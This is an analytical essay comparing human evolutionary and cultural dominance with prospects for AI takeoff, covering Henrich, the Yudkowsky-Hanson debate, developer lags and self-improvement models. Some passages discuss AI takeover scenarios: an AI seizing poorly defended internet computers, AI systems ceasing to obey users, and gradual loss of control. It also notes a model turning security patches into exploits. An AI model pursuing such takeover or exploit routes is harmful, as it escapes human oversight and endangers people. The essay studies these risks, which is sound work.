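A loop like this is hard to start. Many animals learn habits from one another, and chimpanzees in different forests use tools in different ways. In "Why Culture Is Common, but Cultural Evolution Is Rare" (1996), Boyd and Richerson offered a reason the process usually stops there. The mental equipment for accurate copying is a burden, and the first animal to have it finds nothing complicated to copy. Its benefits outweigh that burden only in a group that already has complicated skills, but a group can't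 build up such skills until many of its members have the equipment. Henrich suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that life on the ground got our ancestors past this obstacle by freeing their hands for tools and driving them into larger groups for protection from predators.

Henrich sees the brain as both a cause and a product of culture. He thinks a better brain mainly helps people learn what others have already worked out, while Bostrom thinks it helps them work things out themselves.

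### What toddlers do better than apes

Comparing toddlers with apes can help test the two accounts, because toddlers have human brains but little schooling. If humans are simply cleverer, toddlers should beat apes at every kind of task. But if humans are specialised for learning from others, toddlers should do much better than apes on social problems and about as well as them on other problems.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested this by giving the same set of tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as an experimenter moved it between cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. Others concerned people, such as following someone's gaze or copying how an experimenter got a reward out of a tube.

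The children and the chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent right on the physical tests, and the orangutans got 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 per cent right and the apes got 33 to 36 per cent. The gap was especially wide for learning by watching, where most children succeeded and most apes failed.

Christophe Boesch, who had spent decades studying wild chimpanzees, objected that the conditions were unequal. The children dealt with their own species and had a parent nearby, while the apes dealt with a different species from behind a barrier. Many of the apes were also orphans living in sanctuaries. These differences would probably lower the apes' social scores more than their physical ones, which is the pattern Herrmann's team found. Toddlers have also had two years of adults pointing at things and naming them, so the test does not cleanly separate the effects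 of the brain from those of upbringing.

The physical scores are harder to dismiss, because chimpanzees matched children at counting and tool use even though humans ran the test. This is evidence that the raw difference in reasoning is small at two and a half, but not that it stays small, since the human brain still has a lot of growing to do. A gift for learning from others is also a property of an individual brain. Herrmann's results therefore count against the idea that humans started out better at everything, but not against the idea that their brains are special.

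### Population size and the toolkit

If knowledge accumulates in groups, bigger groups should have more of it. Henrich published a simple model of this in 2004. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, and most copies are worse than the original. Let *a* be the amount by which a typical copy falls short and *b* a measure of how much the copies vary. In a group of *N* learners, the best copy differs from the original by about

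−*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

When this is positive, the best practitioner in each generation is better than the best in the previous one, even though nearly everyone copies badly. When it is negative, the skill decays. If *a* is nine times *b*, the skill improves only in populations above about 4,500. For an easier skill, with *a* eight times *b*, the threshold is about 1,700. A group that shrinks or loses touch with its neighbours could therefore lose its hardest skills while keeping the simple ones.

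Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago and left a population of perhaps a few thousand. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had one of the simplest toolkits on record, about two dozen items. They had no boomerangs, fitted clothing or tools with handles, and they did not eat fish with scales. Archaeologists have found fish bones and bone tools in the island's older deposits, so their ancestors knew how to fish and make bone tools.

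Critics dispute nearly every step from these facts to Henrich's conclusion. People may drop a technique because they no longer need it, and Tasmanians who hunted seals and dived for abalone may have had little reason to fish. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the environment explains the simple toolkit better than the small population does. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) added that the model's results depend on its assumptions about whom people copy, and that the archaeological record doesn't show the link the model predicts between population size and toolkit complexity. Tasmania is also a single case, with no similar island to compare it with.

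Michelle Kline and Boyd (2010) looked for a better test in the Pacific, where many island societies got food from the same ocean. They counted the kinds of tools that each of ten societies had used for fishing and gathering seafood around the time of early contact with Europeans.

| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 |
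| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 |
| Lau (Fiji) | 7,400 | high | 33 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 |

Larger island populations had more kinds of tool, and their tools tended to have more parts. Contact with other islands seems to help too. Yap, which had more contact than Manus, had many more kinds of tool with well under half as many people. The Trobriand Islands are an exception, with plenty of contact but only 19 kinds of tool.

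Even if the effect is real, it is weak. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but only five to six times as many tools, or about 24 per cent more tools for each doubling of the population. Ten societies are also too few to rule out other explanations. For example, better fishing tools might have fed more people and so made the population larger. Mark Collard and colleagues found that the risk of going hungry predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population does, although they later found that population did matter in small farming and herding societies.

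Henrich's critics agree that Tasmanians and Hawaiians learned their techniques from earlier generations and that no individual could have invented the whole set. They doubt only that the number of people determines the pace of discovery. So Henrich's first two steps are much better supported than his third. Someone arguing that running a million copies of an AI would speed up discovery, as a larger human population is supposed to, would need that third step.

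### Why shared knowledge still needs a better brain

An obvious objection is that chimpanzees couldn't use a library if they had one. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg brought a baby chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her for nine months alongside their infant son Donald. They dressed, fed and taught them the same way. Gua learned quickly and surpassed Donald at several practical tasks, but never learned to say a word. The Kelloggs ended the experiment around the time Donald began to imitate her food barks.

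In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines a more extreme case, in which chimpanzees have a device that transfers skills directly between brains, so that nothing any of them learns is ever lost. He suggests that they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. He makes this point in a dialogue, and the imagined speaker he is answering concludes that communication and individual intelligence depend on each other. Gua's case is less extreme but consistent with the thought experiment, because human culture did not make her human. Having a human brain was likewise not enough to save Burke and Wills.

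Yudkowsky gives two further reasons for his claim that evolution kept getting good returns as it improved the brains of hominids (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees). The first is that hominid brains grew. The human brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work with 19 per cent, and more thinking would bring hardly any benefit, natural selection should favour keeping the saving, and brains should shrink. Since brains grew instead, Yudkowsky infers that each improvement in how the brain worked made additional brain tissue more valuable. He puts the human brain at four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while the volumes given above imply a little under three and a half, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

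Yudkowsky also draws on genetics. A single new mutation that raises an individual's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of size *N*. With a 3 per cent advantage and half a million individuals, the chance is 6 per cent and the spread takes about 875 generations. With a 0.3 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had given a much smaller advantage than the one before, evolution would have slowed almost to a halt. It didn't, so Yudkowsky concludes that brains had not become steadily harder to improve in any way that mattered.

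This does show that the benefits continued, but not where they came from. On Henrich's account, bigger brains stayed useful because there was more and more to learn from other people. In an animal that lived alone, the same growth might have wasted energy. Yudkowsky himself notes that competition for mates could have increased the benefits of intelligence, if everybody wanted the partner who seemed slightly cleverer. Either way, the fossil record reflects how much a better brain benefited an ape in a particular kind of society, which may be a poor guide to AI.

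The evidence does not cleanly separate how much of human dominance came from individual intelligence and how much from accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees have fairly good brains but very little accumulated knowledge, and they do not dominate other species. Humans who lose access to the right knowledge can starve even when food is nearby. The premise that individual intelligence made humans dominant is true only in the sense that intelligence was necessary, not that it was enough.

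### Whether the jump can happen again

Humans rose quickly by the standards of evolution, and people who expect a sudden takeoff in AI often cite this. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave an influential reply, which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that natural selection had favored chimpanzees for living well as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. Quite simple changes might have made them far better at culture, but those changes went unused for millions of years because they brought no immediate benefit to any individual. When circumstances changed and such abilities became beneficial, selection quickly took up the unused changes.

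Christiano thought AI developers were in a different position because they try to make systems useful from the start. He expected them to take easy improvements as they find them. If he is right, AI systems should become more useful at a fairly steady rate, with somewhat worse systems always arriving before much better ones.

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in 2021. Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had explained why the history of AI might differ from that of humans, and then assumed without further argument that the difference would make AI's history smooth. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that selection for chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also do nuclear physics, and that its differences from a chimpanzee's brain took only a modest number of genes. He concluded that some small changes to a mind must make it capable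 of a very wide range of tasks at once, and that AI developers might come across one. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10 per cent of its effect on the world.

He did accept that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality on purpose. Events since 2021 fit Christiano's view so far, because each generation of language models has attracted many paying users before the next one arrived. That may not continue, and Yudkowsky had said that people can always find precursors in hindsight.

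*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds Christiano's answer plausible but not convincing. Its author breaks it into two claims: that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and that AI developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement. The author puts the probability of the first at 50 per cent and the second at 30 per cent, but calls the questions very hard to pin down. Christiano's answer requires both claims, and if they were independent, the probability that both are true would be 15 per cent.

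The second figure is low partly because of the history of AI. Researchers largely abandoned neural networks, the basis of today's systems, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a discouraging book about them, *Perceptrons*, in 1969. Developers also train their systems with an automatic process they only partly understand, so they could miss an important ability for much the same reasons that evolution did.

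The essay also draws on experiments by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland to explain why culture might take off suddenly even without a backlog. If each act of copying succeeds with probability *p*, a skill passes down a chain whose expected length is 1/(1 − *p*). That is 10 people at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. A species that gets slightly better at copying can therefore keep its discoveries for much longer, and may go from losing skills to gaining them without any large change in the brain.

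In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that humans made a dramatic advance over chimpanzees that cannot be repeated. He identifies two differences between chimpanzees and modern humans that he calls zero-to-one steps. Humans have a symbolic language in which they can state and develop theories, and they improve on the technology of their ancestors. A species can go from no physics to some physics only once. Later refinements can make its predictions more accurate but won't compare with that first step. A chimpanzee has no concept of an election or an atom, whereas a human can say a good deal about any future intelligence, because that intelligence will have to obey the same physics and face some of the same economic trade-offs.

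Vinding adds that neither step came soon after the split from chimpanzees. Both happened between early humans and modern ones, through culture, over many thousands of years. This timing supports his case against crediting a sudden improvement in the brain, but it also weakens the phrase "zero-to-one". If the change took hundreds of thousands of years and sped up in recent centuries, it doesn't look much like an abrupt shift that is already complete.

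Yudkowsky had responded to a similar argument in 2013. He agreed that humans may have reached a real threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but doubted that they were close to fully crossing it. Humans pass on skills slowly and badly, through years of talk and practice. A group of AIs might be able to copy a complete skill from one to another, or duplicate its best scientist a thousand times. On that view, humans could be 1 per cent of the way across.

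He then raised an objection to his own argument. Going from no accumulation to a little may bring most of the gain, so a thousand beings with perfect memory and communication would still lose to a hundred million with the ordinary human kind. He replied that people had been talking and writing for thousands of years before the printing press, so if the big gain came only from starting to share knowledge, printing should not have mattered so much. Its effect is decent evidence that better ways of sharing knowledge still brought gains in the fifteenth century. It is unclear how much more machines could gain, but the formula for chains of copying suggests that it depends on how much people still lose. Perfect copying would add little for a printed theorem, which hardly degrades, but it could add a great deal for a surgeon's or an engineer's practical skill, most of which is lost when its owner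 dies.

### An AI that starts with the library

Several recent writers apply the collective explanation of human success to AI. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that modern humans hardly differ biologically from ancient humans, but their knowledge and tools would make them look superintelligent by comparison. They expect people equipped with AI to keep gaining power in the same way. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2025 that large AI models are best seen as a cultural technology that, like writing or print, gives people access to what others have learned.

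In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) call it a category error to say that AI will surpass human intelligence. They argue that the tests behind this claim compare a machine with one person, but human intelligence belongs to groups. They add that AI systems learn from a narrow part of human culture, since about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the more than 7,000 languages people speak.

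Their point about the tests is fair. They also say that AI systems process information in isolation and don't cooperate, but this was already out of date when they wrote it. Developers were running groups of AI agents that divided up a task and passed results to one another. And if intelligence belongs to groups, the right comparison for humanity is a large number of AI systems that learn from one another and from everything people have written. Such a group might surpass humanity even if no single member could.

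The explanations of human dominance have different implications for AI. If humans came to dominate mainly because they had better individual brains, the species comparison would apply quite directly. An AI that reasons much better than people could gain a large advantage over them even though they have the same books, just as a chimpanzee living next to a university can't use the knowledge there.

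If accumulated knowledge was the main reason *Homo sapiens* came to dominate, an AI trained on humanity's writing skips the slowest part of the process. Humans spent most of their 300,000 years with very little writing to learn from, so the time they took doesn't indicate how long an AI would need. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* illustrates the importance of accumulated knowledge by imagining somebody in 1950 with the computers and code to train a modern language model. Without the internet to train on, the model might not have been able to do very much.

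But this inheritance doesn't put an AI ahead of humanity the way humans are ahead of gorillas. Gorillas never had access to what humans knew, while people wrote the library that AI learns from and can still use it. To gain a comparable lead through knowledge, an AI would need to add a great deal that people don't know. Grace also notes that much of what a society knows isn't in the library. People pick up customs by living among others, and a factory owner benefits from the work of engineers who may never have written down how they did it. She thinks AI systems could learn such things too if people give them the same opportunities.

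The evidence favours the view that humans needed both a brain that could learn from others and a long time to accumulate knowledge. An AI that learns well would start with both the ability to learn and the knowledge humans have accumulated. It would also escape some of the limits that made human accumulation slow. A person takes twenty or thirty years to become an expert and then has perhaps forty years to teach a few successors, imperfectly. A trained AI system is a file that its owner can copy, along with everything it has learned, in hours or less. Henrich's explanation therefore gives little reason to fear one machine that is somewhat cleverer than a person, but more reason to worry about many machines that can learn from each other faster than people can learn from them.

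## Whether an advantage spreads or stays with its holder

In a November 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's post "Surprised by Brains", Hanson explained why chimpanzees gained nothing from the changes that gave humans better brains. His explanation is about how an improvement passes from one holder to another, which also determines how far ahead an AI developer, or an AI, could get.

### Genes, ideas and mind designs

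Yudkowsky's post is a dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe but have never met an intelligent creature. They disagree about what the new apes with language will achieve. The sceptic expects chimpanzees to keep up, because they share 95 per cent of their genes with the hominids and so should be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee will take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return is worth.

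In a comment reprinted in his volume with Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when protohumans stumbled on a better brain, they could not pass it to chimpanzees. The innovation could spread only as humans spread. Among humans, innovations also spread through imitation and talk. Different languages, cultures and standards slow this, but enough information gets through to limit how far ahead the first holder gets. Hanson asked what would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

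Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that an AI's advantage would not spread to humans. He expected an AI to gain mostly by redesigning its own mind and, to a lesser extent, by running on better hardware. He doubted that AIs would trade such improvements with one another. Even if they did, he wrote, a person could not install a better algorithm for the cortex or faster neurons. By the time anyone had the technology for that, an AI could use the same resources to build a much better brain from scratch. He added that humans can now move genes between species, but they had to get far ahead of chimpanzees first.

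Hanson replied that this was the key point and that he was still waiting for Yudkowsky to argue for it. He asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon spread to the others.

Hanson was asking whether an advance would reach other AIs, and Yudkowsky had answered that it would not reach people. Both could be right, because AI systems might share every improvement among themselves. Growth would then be distributed, with no system far ahead of the rest, but people could still fall behind all of them, as gorillas fell behind humans.

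Yudkowsky's barrier stops less than the one between humans and chimpanzees, because it applies to the design of a mind but not to most of what the mind produces. If an AI works out how to make a new antibiotic, a chemist can follow the recipe without thinking like the AI, while a chimpanzee can't follow a human recipe at all. People can also rent or build a better AI and use its abilities as a client uses a lawyer's. That works as long as the AI does what its users ask. If AI systems stopped doing so, people could not close the gap by improving themselves.

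### What a rival developer can copy

For now, an advance reaches other AIs only if it reaches other developers. Hanson thought that information about an innovation now leaks to competitors more easily than it once did. In his post "Friendliness Factors", he attributed this partly to shared standards, which help rivals use what leaks. Yudkowsky added that any number of people can use a good design unless patents prevent it, but that an AI that took over the internet's badly defended computers might then keep other AIs off them.

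A leading AI developer has both designs that others could use and machines that they can't. Its advantages run roughly as follows, from the easiest for a rival to get to the hardest:

1. Published methods reach everyone who reads them. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017, so a technique that helps one developer will often help the others.
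2. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they hold what the model has learned. A rival with the file and enough chips can run the model at once, without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights. Others guard them, and a thief who got the file would have the whole model.
3. Distilled behaviour is a partial substitute for the weights. A developer pays to use a rival's model, collects its answers to a great many questions, and trains a new model to give similar ones. The copy is usually imperfect, and nobody outside can start until the original is available to use.
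4. Secret training methods are harder to get, because a rival has to rediscover them, steal them or hire somebody who knows them. When OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, it did not explain in detail how it had trained it. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did as well on several tests, and published its method.
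5. Computing hardware doesn't copy at all. A rival has to buy the chips, find the electricity and wait for the builders, and two companies can't both have full use of the same chip.

Hardware matters less for catching up than its place on the list suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot, a Chinese company, used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, while GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5's computation speculative, but even if it is three times too high, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5's score with about a quarter of the computation. Hardware still limits how many copies of a trained model a company can run.

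In 2008, a commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* argued that AI would spread less easily than farming or industry, because those were easy to reverse-engineer, while a developer can keep an AI's code on its own server. Distillation partly overcomes this barrier, since it needs only the answers that the server sends out. A developer that used its best model only in private, like Hanson's UberTool, would prevent distillation.

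Developers may also become less willing to share. Yudkowsky suggested that competitors share information when they have similar values and expect gradual gains, and withhold it when they think the first to arrive will get everything. For this reason, he thought AI projects with different values would be less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to share the mouse with other scientists. If he was right, developers who came to expect a local takeover would keep more secrets, which would make such a takeover somewhat more likely.

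### How a lag turns into a lead

Suppose that rivals need a time *L* to reach the level of capability the leader has today, and that capability doubles in a time *D*. By the time the rivals get there, the leader has moved on. If both keep up the same pace, the leader's advantage is

advantage = 2^(*L*/*D*)

| Rivals catch up in (*L*) | Capability doubles in (*D*) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
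| 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 1 month | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1 week | over 100,000 times |

Hanson expected the economy to double every week to every month. If AI capability doubled that fast and rivals still took four months to catch up, the leader would be between 16 and more than 100,000 times ahead, far from the moderate inequality he predicted. One of his three reasons for expecting the advantage to shrink depends on the assumption that the first mover's head start lasts for "some fixed ratio of a doubling time". This avoids the large gap because the head start shortens whenever the doubling time does. If the two are always equal, the leader is only ever 2 times ahead, but rivals have to catch up within a week when capability doubles every week.

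Rivals may not be able to keep up. A rival that repeats the leader's work at the same pace, four months later, stays four months behind however fast both go. Suppose the leader's doubling time falls from four months to one. Over the next four months, its advantage grows from twofold to sixteenfold, and it stays there even after the rival speeds up too. To hold the advantage at twofold, the rival would have to cut its lag to one month, which means getting better at copying as well as at research.

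AI can probably help a developer work backwards from a rival's product to the method behind it, since it can already work backwards from a security fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, describes a case from October 2026. The code for a security fix in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each.

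Other steps, such as building a data centre or hiring away a competitor's engineer, are harder to speed up. A hardware shortage would also slow the leader if it needed more chips to keep improving. Rivals would be worst off if the leader could improve quickly through better software alone while they were still waiting for the chips to run a copy of its system.

The formula measures capability, not power. If capability means the length of task a model can finish, a 16-fold lead means the leader's model can do a job that takes a person two working days, while the rival's can do one that takes an hour. A company with that lead would probably win a lot of contracts, but it would not automatically have sixteen times as much money or as many police on its side. Nobody has the experience to say what a company with a 100,000-fold lead could do.

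Present leads look small when measured by training efficiency, which does have a doubling time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 better methods had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. A developer whose methods were four months out of date would need over a third more computing than the leader for the same result, which is expensive but wouldn't prevent it from competing.

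### How far behind the followers are

Developers don't announce when they reach a given level in private, so researchers can't measure *L* directly for every developer. Instead, they mostly compare closed models, which a developer keeps on its own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it measured the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

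Four months is near the low end of plausible estimates of the lag, partly because it depends on a lenient test. Epoch counts an open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamplings of the test scores. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch also gives the average gap as 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public tests.

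In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

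| Comparison | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
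| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and US models, general index (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

The lags show no clear trend. Epoch's general figure rose slightly while AISI's figure for hacking fell. Epoch's more recent figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range, though it comes from a different set of tests. In all of these measurements, followers usually reach the same capability within a year.

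The leading models are closer to one another than open models are to them. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Since then, Epoch counts 17 leading models up to June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. A company sometimes overtakes itself, so The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* overstates the competition when it describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months without a break. Some of the other changes in the lead were too small to be statistically significant.

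These figures are also backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) distinguishes the time open models take to match a given level from their distance to the best model. On a different index, GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. The 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach 60.

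That is a serious weakness in the lag as a warning. In the example of the leader whose doubling time falls from four months to one, suppose the rival never speeds up. For the next four months it still reaches each level exactly four months after the leader did, because the leader reached those levels before the change. The measured lag stays at four months while the leader's advantage grows from 2 times to 16 times. The gap in capability on a given day, such as Epoch's 8 points, would show the leader pulling away much sooner.

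Models kept from general release make the true lag longer than the published one. Epoch warns that the leading developers don't always release their most capable models, whether for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and its index leaves out models without enough public test results. Its data include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, but neither has a score. If a developer uses a model privately for two months before anyone else can test it, a measured lag of four months is really six. That raises the advantage from 2 times to about 2.8 if capability doubles every four months, and from 16 times to 64 if it doubles every month.

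Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, but it warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

So far, the evidence favours Hanson on whether one developer can keep an advance to itself. Rivals have matched most public advances within months, including some whose methods the inventor kept secret. But Yudkowsky's barrier was between AI and people, rather than between developers. When an open model catches up with a closed one, people get a better tool, but their own minds don't improve. Quick copying may even increase the risk of a slow loss of control to AI systems in general, because more systems get each improvement and nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded.

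### Whether AI speeds up its own improvement

Today's lags would matter much more if *D* fell sharply, and Yudkowsky expected it to fall because AI would improve itself. In another post from the debate, he compared this to the first nuclear reactor. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked uranium and graphite until each splitting atom caused, on average, slightly more than one other to split. The average was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough at that rate for fourteen doublings, or an increase of about 16,000 times. With an average of 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number would be for a self-improving AI, though he called the analogy inexact because a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice.

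Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate something like that number. In their basic model, developers find better methods with the help of the methods they already have and the AI they have already built. The model depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the percentage by which the discovery of new methods speeds up when existing methods get 1 per cent more efficient, apart from any help from AI
- *b* is the percentage by which it speeds up when AI gets 1 per cent more capable
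- *c* is the percentage by which AI gets more capable when methods get 1 per cent more efficient

With the number of researchers and computers fixed, progress in methods keeps accelerating if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

If the total is 1, the doubling time stays constant, and if it is less than 1, growth slows. In most industries *a* is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so whether the total reaches 1 depends on how much AI adds. With invented figures of 0.5 for *a*, 0.6 for *b* and 0.5 for *c*, the total is 0.8 and growth slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, *b* would be 1.2 and the total would be 1.1.

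If *b* rose just above 1, growth would accelerate slowly. At 1.1, the growth rate rises by only about 7 per cent each time efficiency doubles, so the acceleration could go on for some time before anyone was sure of it. It could also stop, because *b* would fall again if AI ran short of human judgment, data, or computers for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might get much better at finding faster algorithms without getting much better at other work, in which case an acceleration inside a laboratory would have less effect outside it.

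They then fit the model to existing data. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain per point has been about 9 per cent since developers launched coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own. By this estimate, AI progress is not yet accelerating without outside help, but the figure has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

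Even below the threshold, *D* can fall if developers add enough chips and staff, but it could also rise. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential, because putting more agents and computing on a problem also adds waste and repetition. Linear progress would help followers. If capability rises by one unit a month, a leader at 10 units is well ahead of a rival at 6, but by the time the leader reaches 100 and the rival 96, the same four-month lag hardly matters.

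The model treats AI development as a single process, so it concerns *D* and does not address who benefits. But we can combine its estimate with Epoch's gap of 8 points. If each point adds 9 per cent to research productivity, a developer whose staff use a model 8 points better than a rival's gets about twice as much research from the same effort. At 15 per cent a point, it gets about three times as much. An advantage like that could produce further advantages, which is what Yudkowsky meant by recursivity.

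But in practice, the rival's staff can pay for access to the best model on the market instead of using their own company's, and then their research speeds up too. A developer that sells access to its best model, rather than keeping it for its own researchers, therefore passes much of this advantage on to its competitors.

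## When one human population displaced another

Cases where one human population displaced another fall between the two comparisons, because many of the displaced populations could talk to the newcomers and learn from them, which gorillas could not do with humans. We can also use these cases to test Hanson's claim that the first to adopt a new growth mode have displaced others less with each transition.

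Most of the evidence is newer than the claim, which Hanson published in *Outside View of Singularity* in 2008. Geneticists have since read DNA from thousands of ancient skeletons. They compare people who lived in a region before and after newcomers arrived to estimate how much of the later population's ancestry came from the earlier one. An estimate of 10 per cent means that about a tenth of a later person's ancestors at the time of the arrival were locals. It doesn't show whether the other locals died in fights, caught diseases or just had fewer children.

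### Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of meeting the modern humans who finally replaced them. The two groups interbred, and living people whose ancestors come from outside Africa have some Neanderthal ancestry. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* puts the share at 2 to 3 per cent, and *Comparing Neanderthal introgression maps reveals core agreement but substantial heterogeneity* puts it at 1 to 2 per cent. The other 97 per cent or more came from modern humans. *Ancient DNA and the rewriting of human history* calls this a "leaky replacement".

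The 2 per cent figure may exaggerate how badly Neanderthals did. If there were 49 modern humans for every Neanderthal, the groups merged completely, and everybody had the same number of children, Neanderthal ancestry would still be 2 per cent. Neanderthals probably did live in small, scattered groups, and natural selection later removed some of their DNA from the mixed population. Researchers still disagree about how much of their disappearance was due to competition, climate or bad luck.

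Unlike the chimpanzees in Hanson's account, Neanderthals exchanged genes with modern humans, but they still vanished as a separate people. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* reports that relatives of early modern humans had already left DNA in Neanderthals around 200,000 years ago, some 160,000 years before the Neanderthals disappeared. If being a modern human were enough to win, Neanderthals might have lost then. The later arrivals may have known more or been more numerous than the earlier ones, though nobody knows what made the difference.

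### Farmers and foragers

The spread of farming is a better test of whether sharing ideas prevents displacement. Farmers and foragers were both modern humans with language, and a forager could learn to plant seeds by watching a neighbour.

Archaeologists long argued about whether farming spread across Europe because foragers copied it or because farmers moved in. According to *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, ancient DNA shifted the debate towards migration, which began from the Aegean and western Anatolia (in modern Turkey) about 8,600 years ago. In *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier studies, which found that the farmers' descendants mixed with local foragers but replaced 70 to 100 per cent of local ancestry between 6500 and 4000 BC.

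Farming reached Denmark more than a thousand years after it reached central Europe, so Danish foragers had about forty generations to learn it from farmers living not far to the south. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* finds that the change to farming was still abrupt, and that local foragers contributed little ancestry to the population that followed.

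In central Anatolia, by contrast, people seem to have taken up farming without much migration. *Late Pleistocene human genome suggests a local origin for the first farmers* compares a forager who lived there 15,000 years ago with early farmers and finds 80 to 90 per cent genetic continuity. The comparison relies on a single forager, but it suggests that people could avoid being displaced if they adopted farming early, near where it began.

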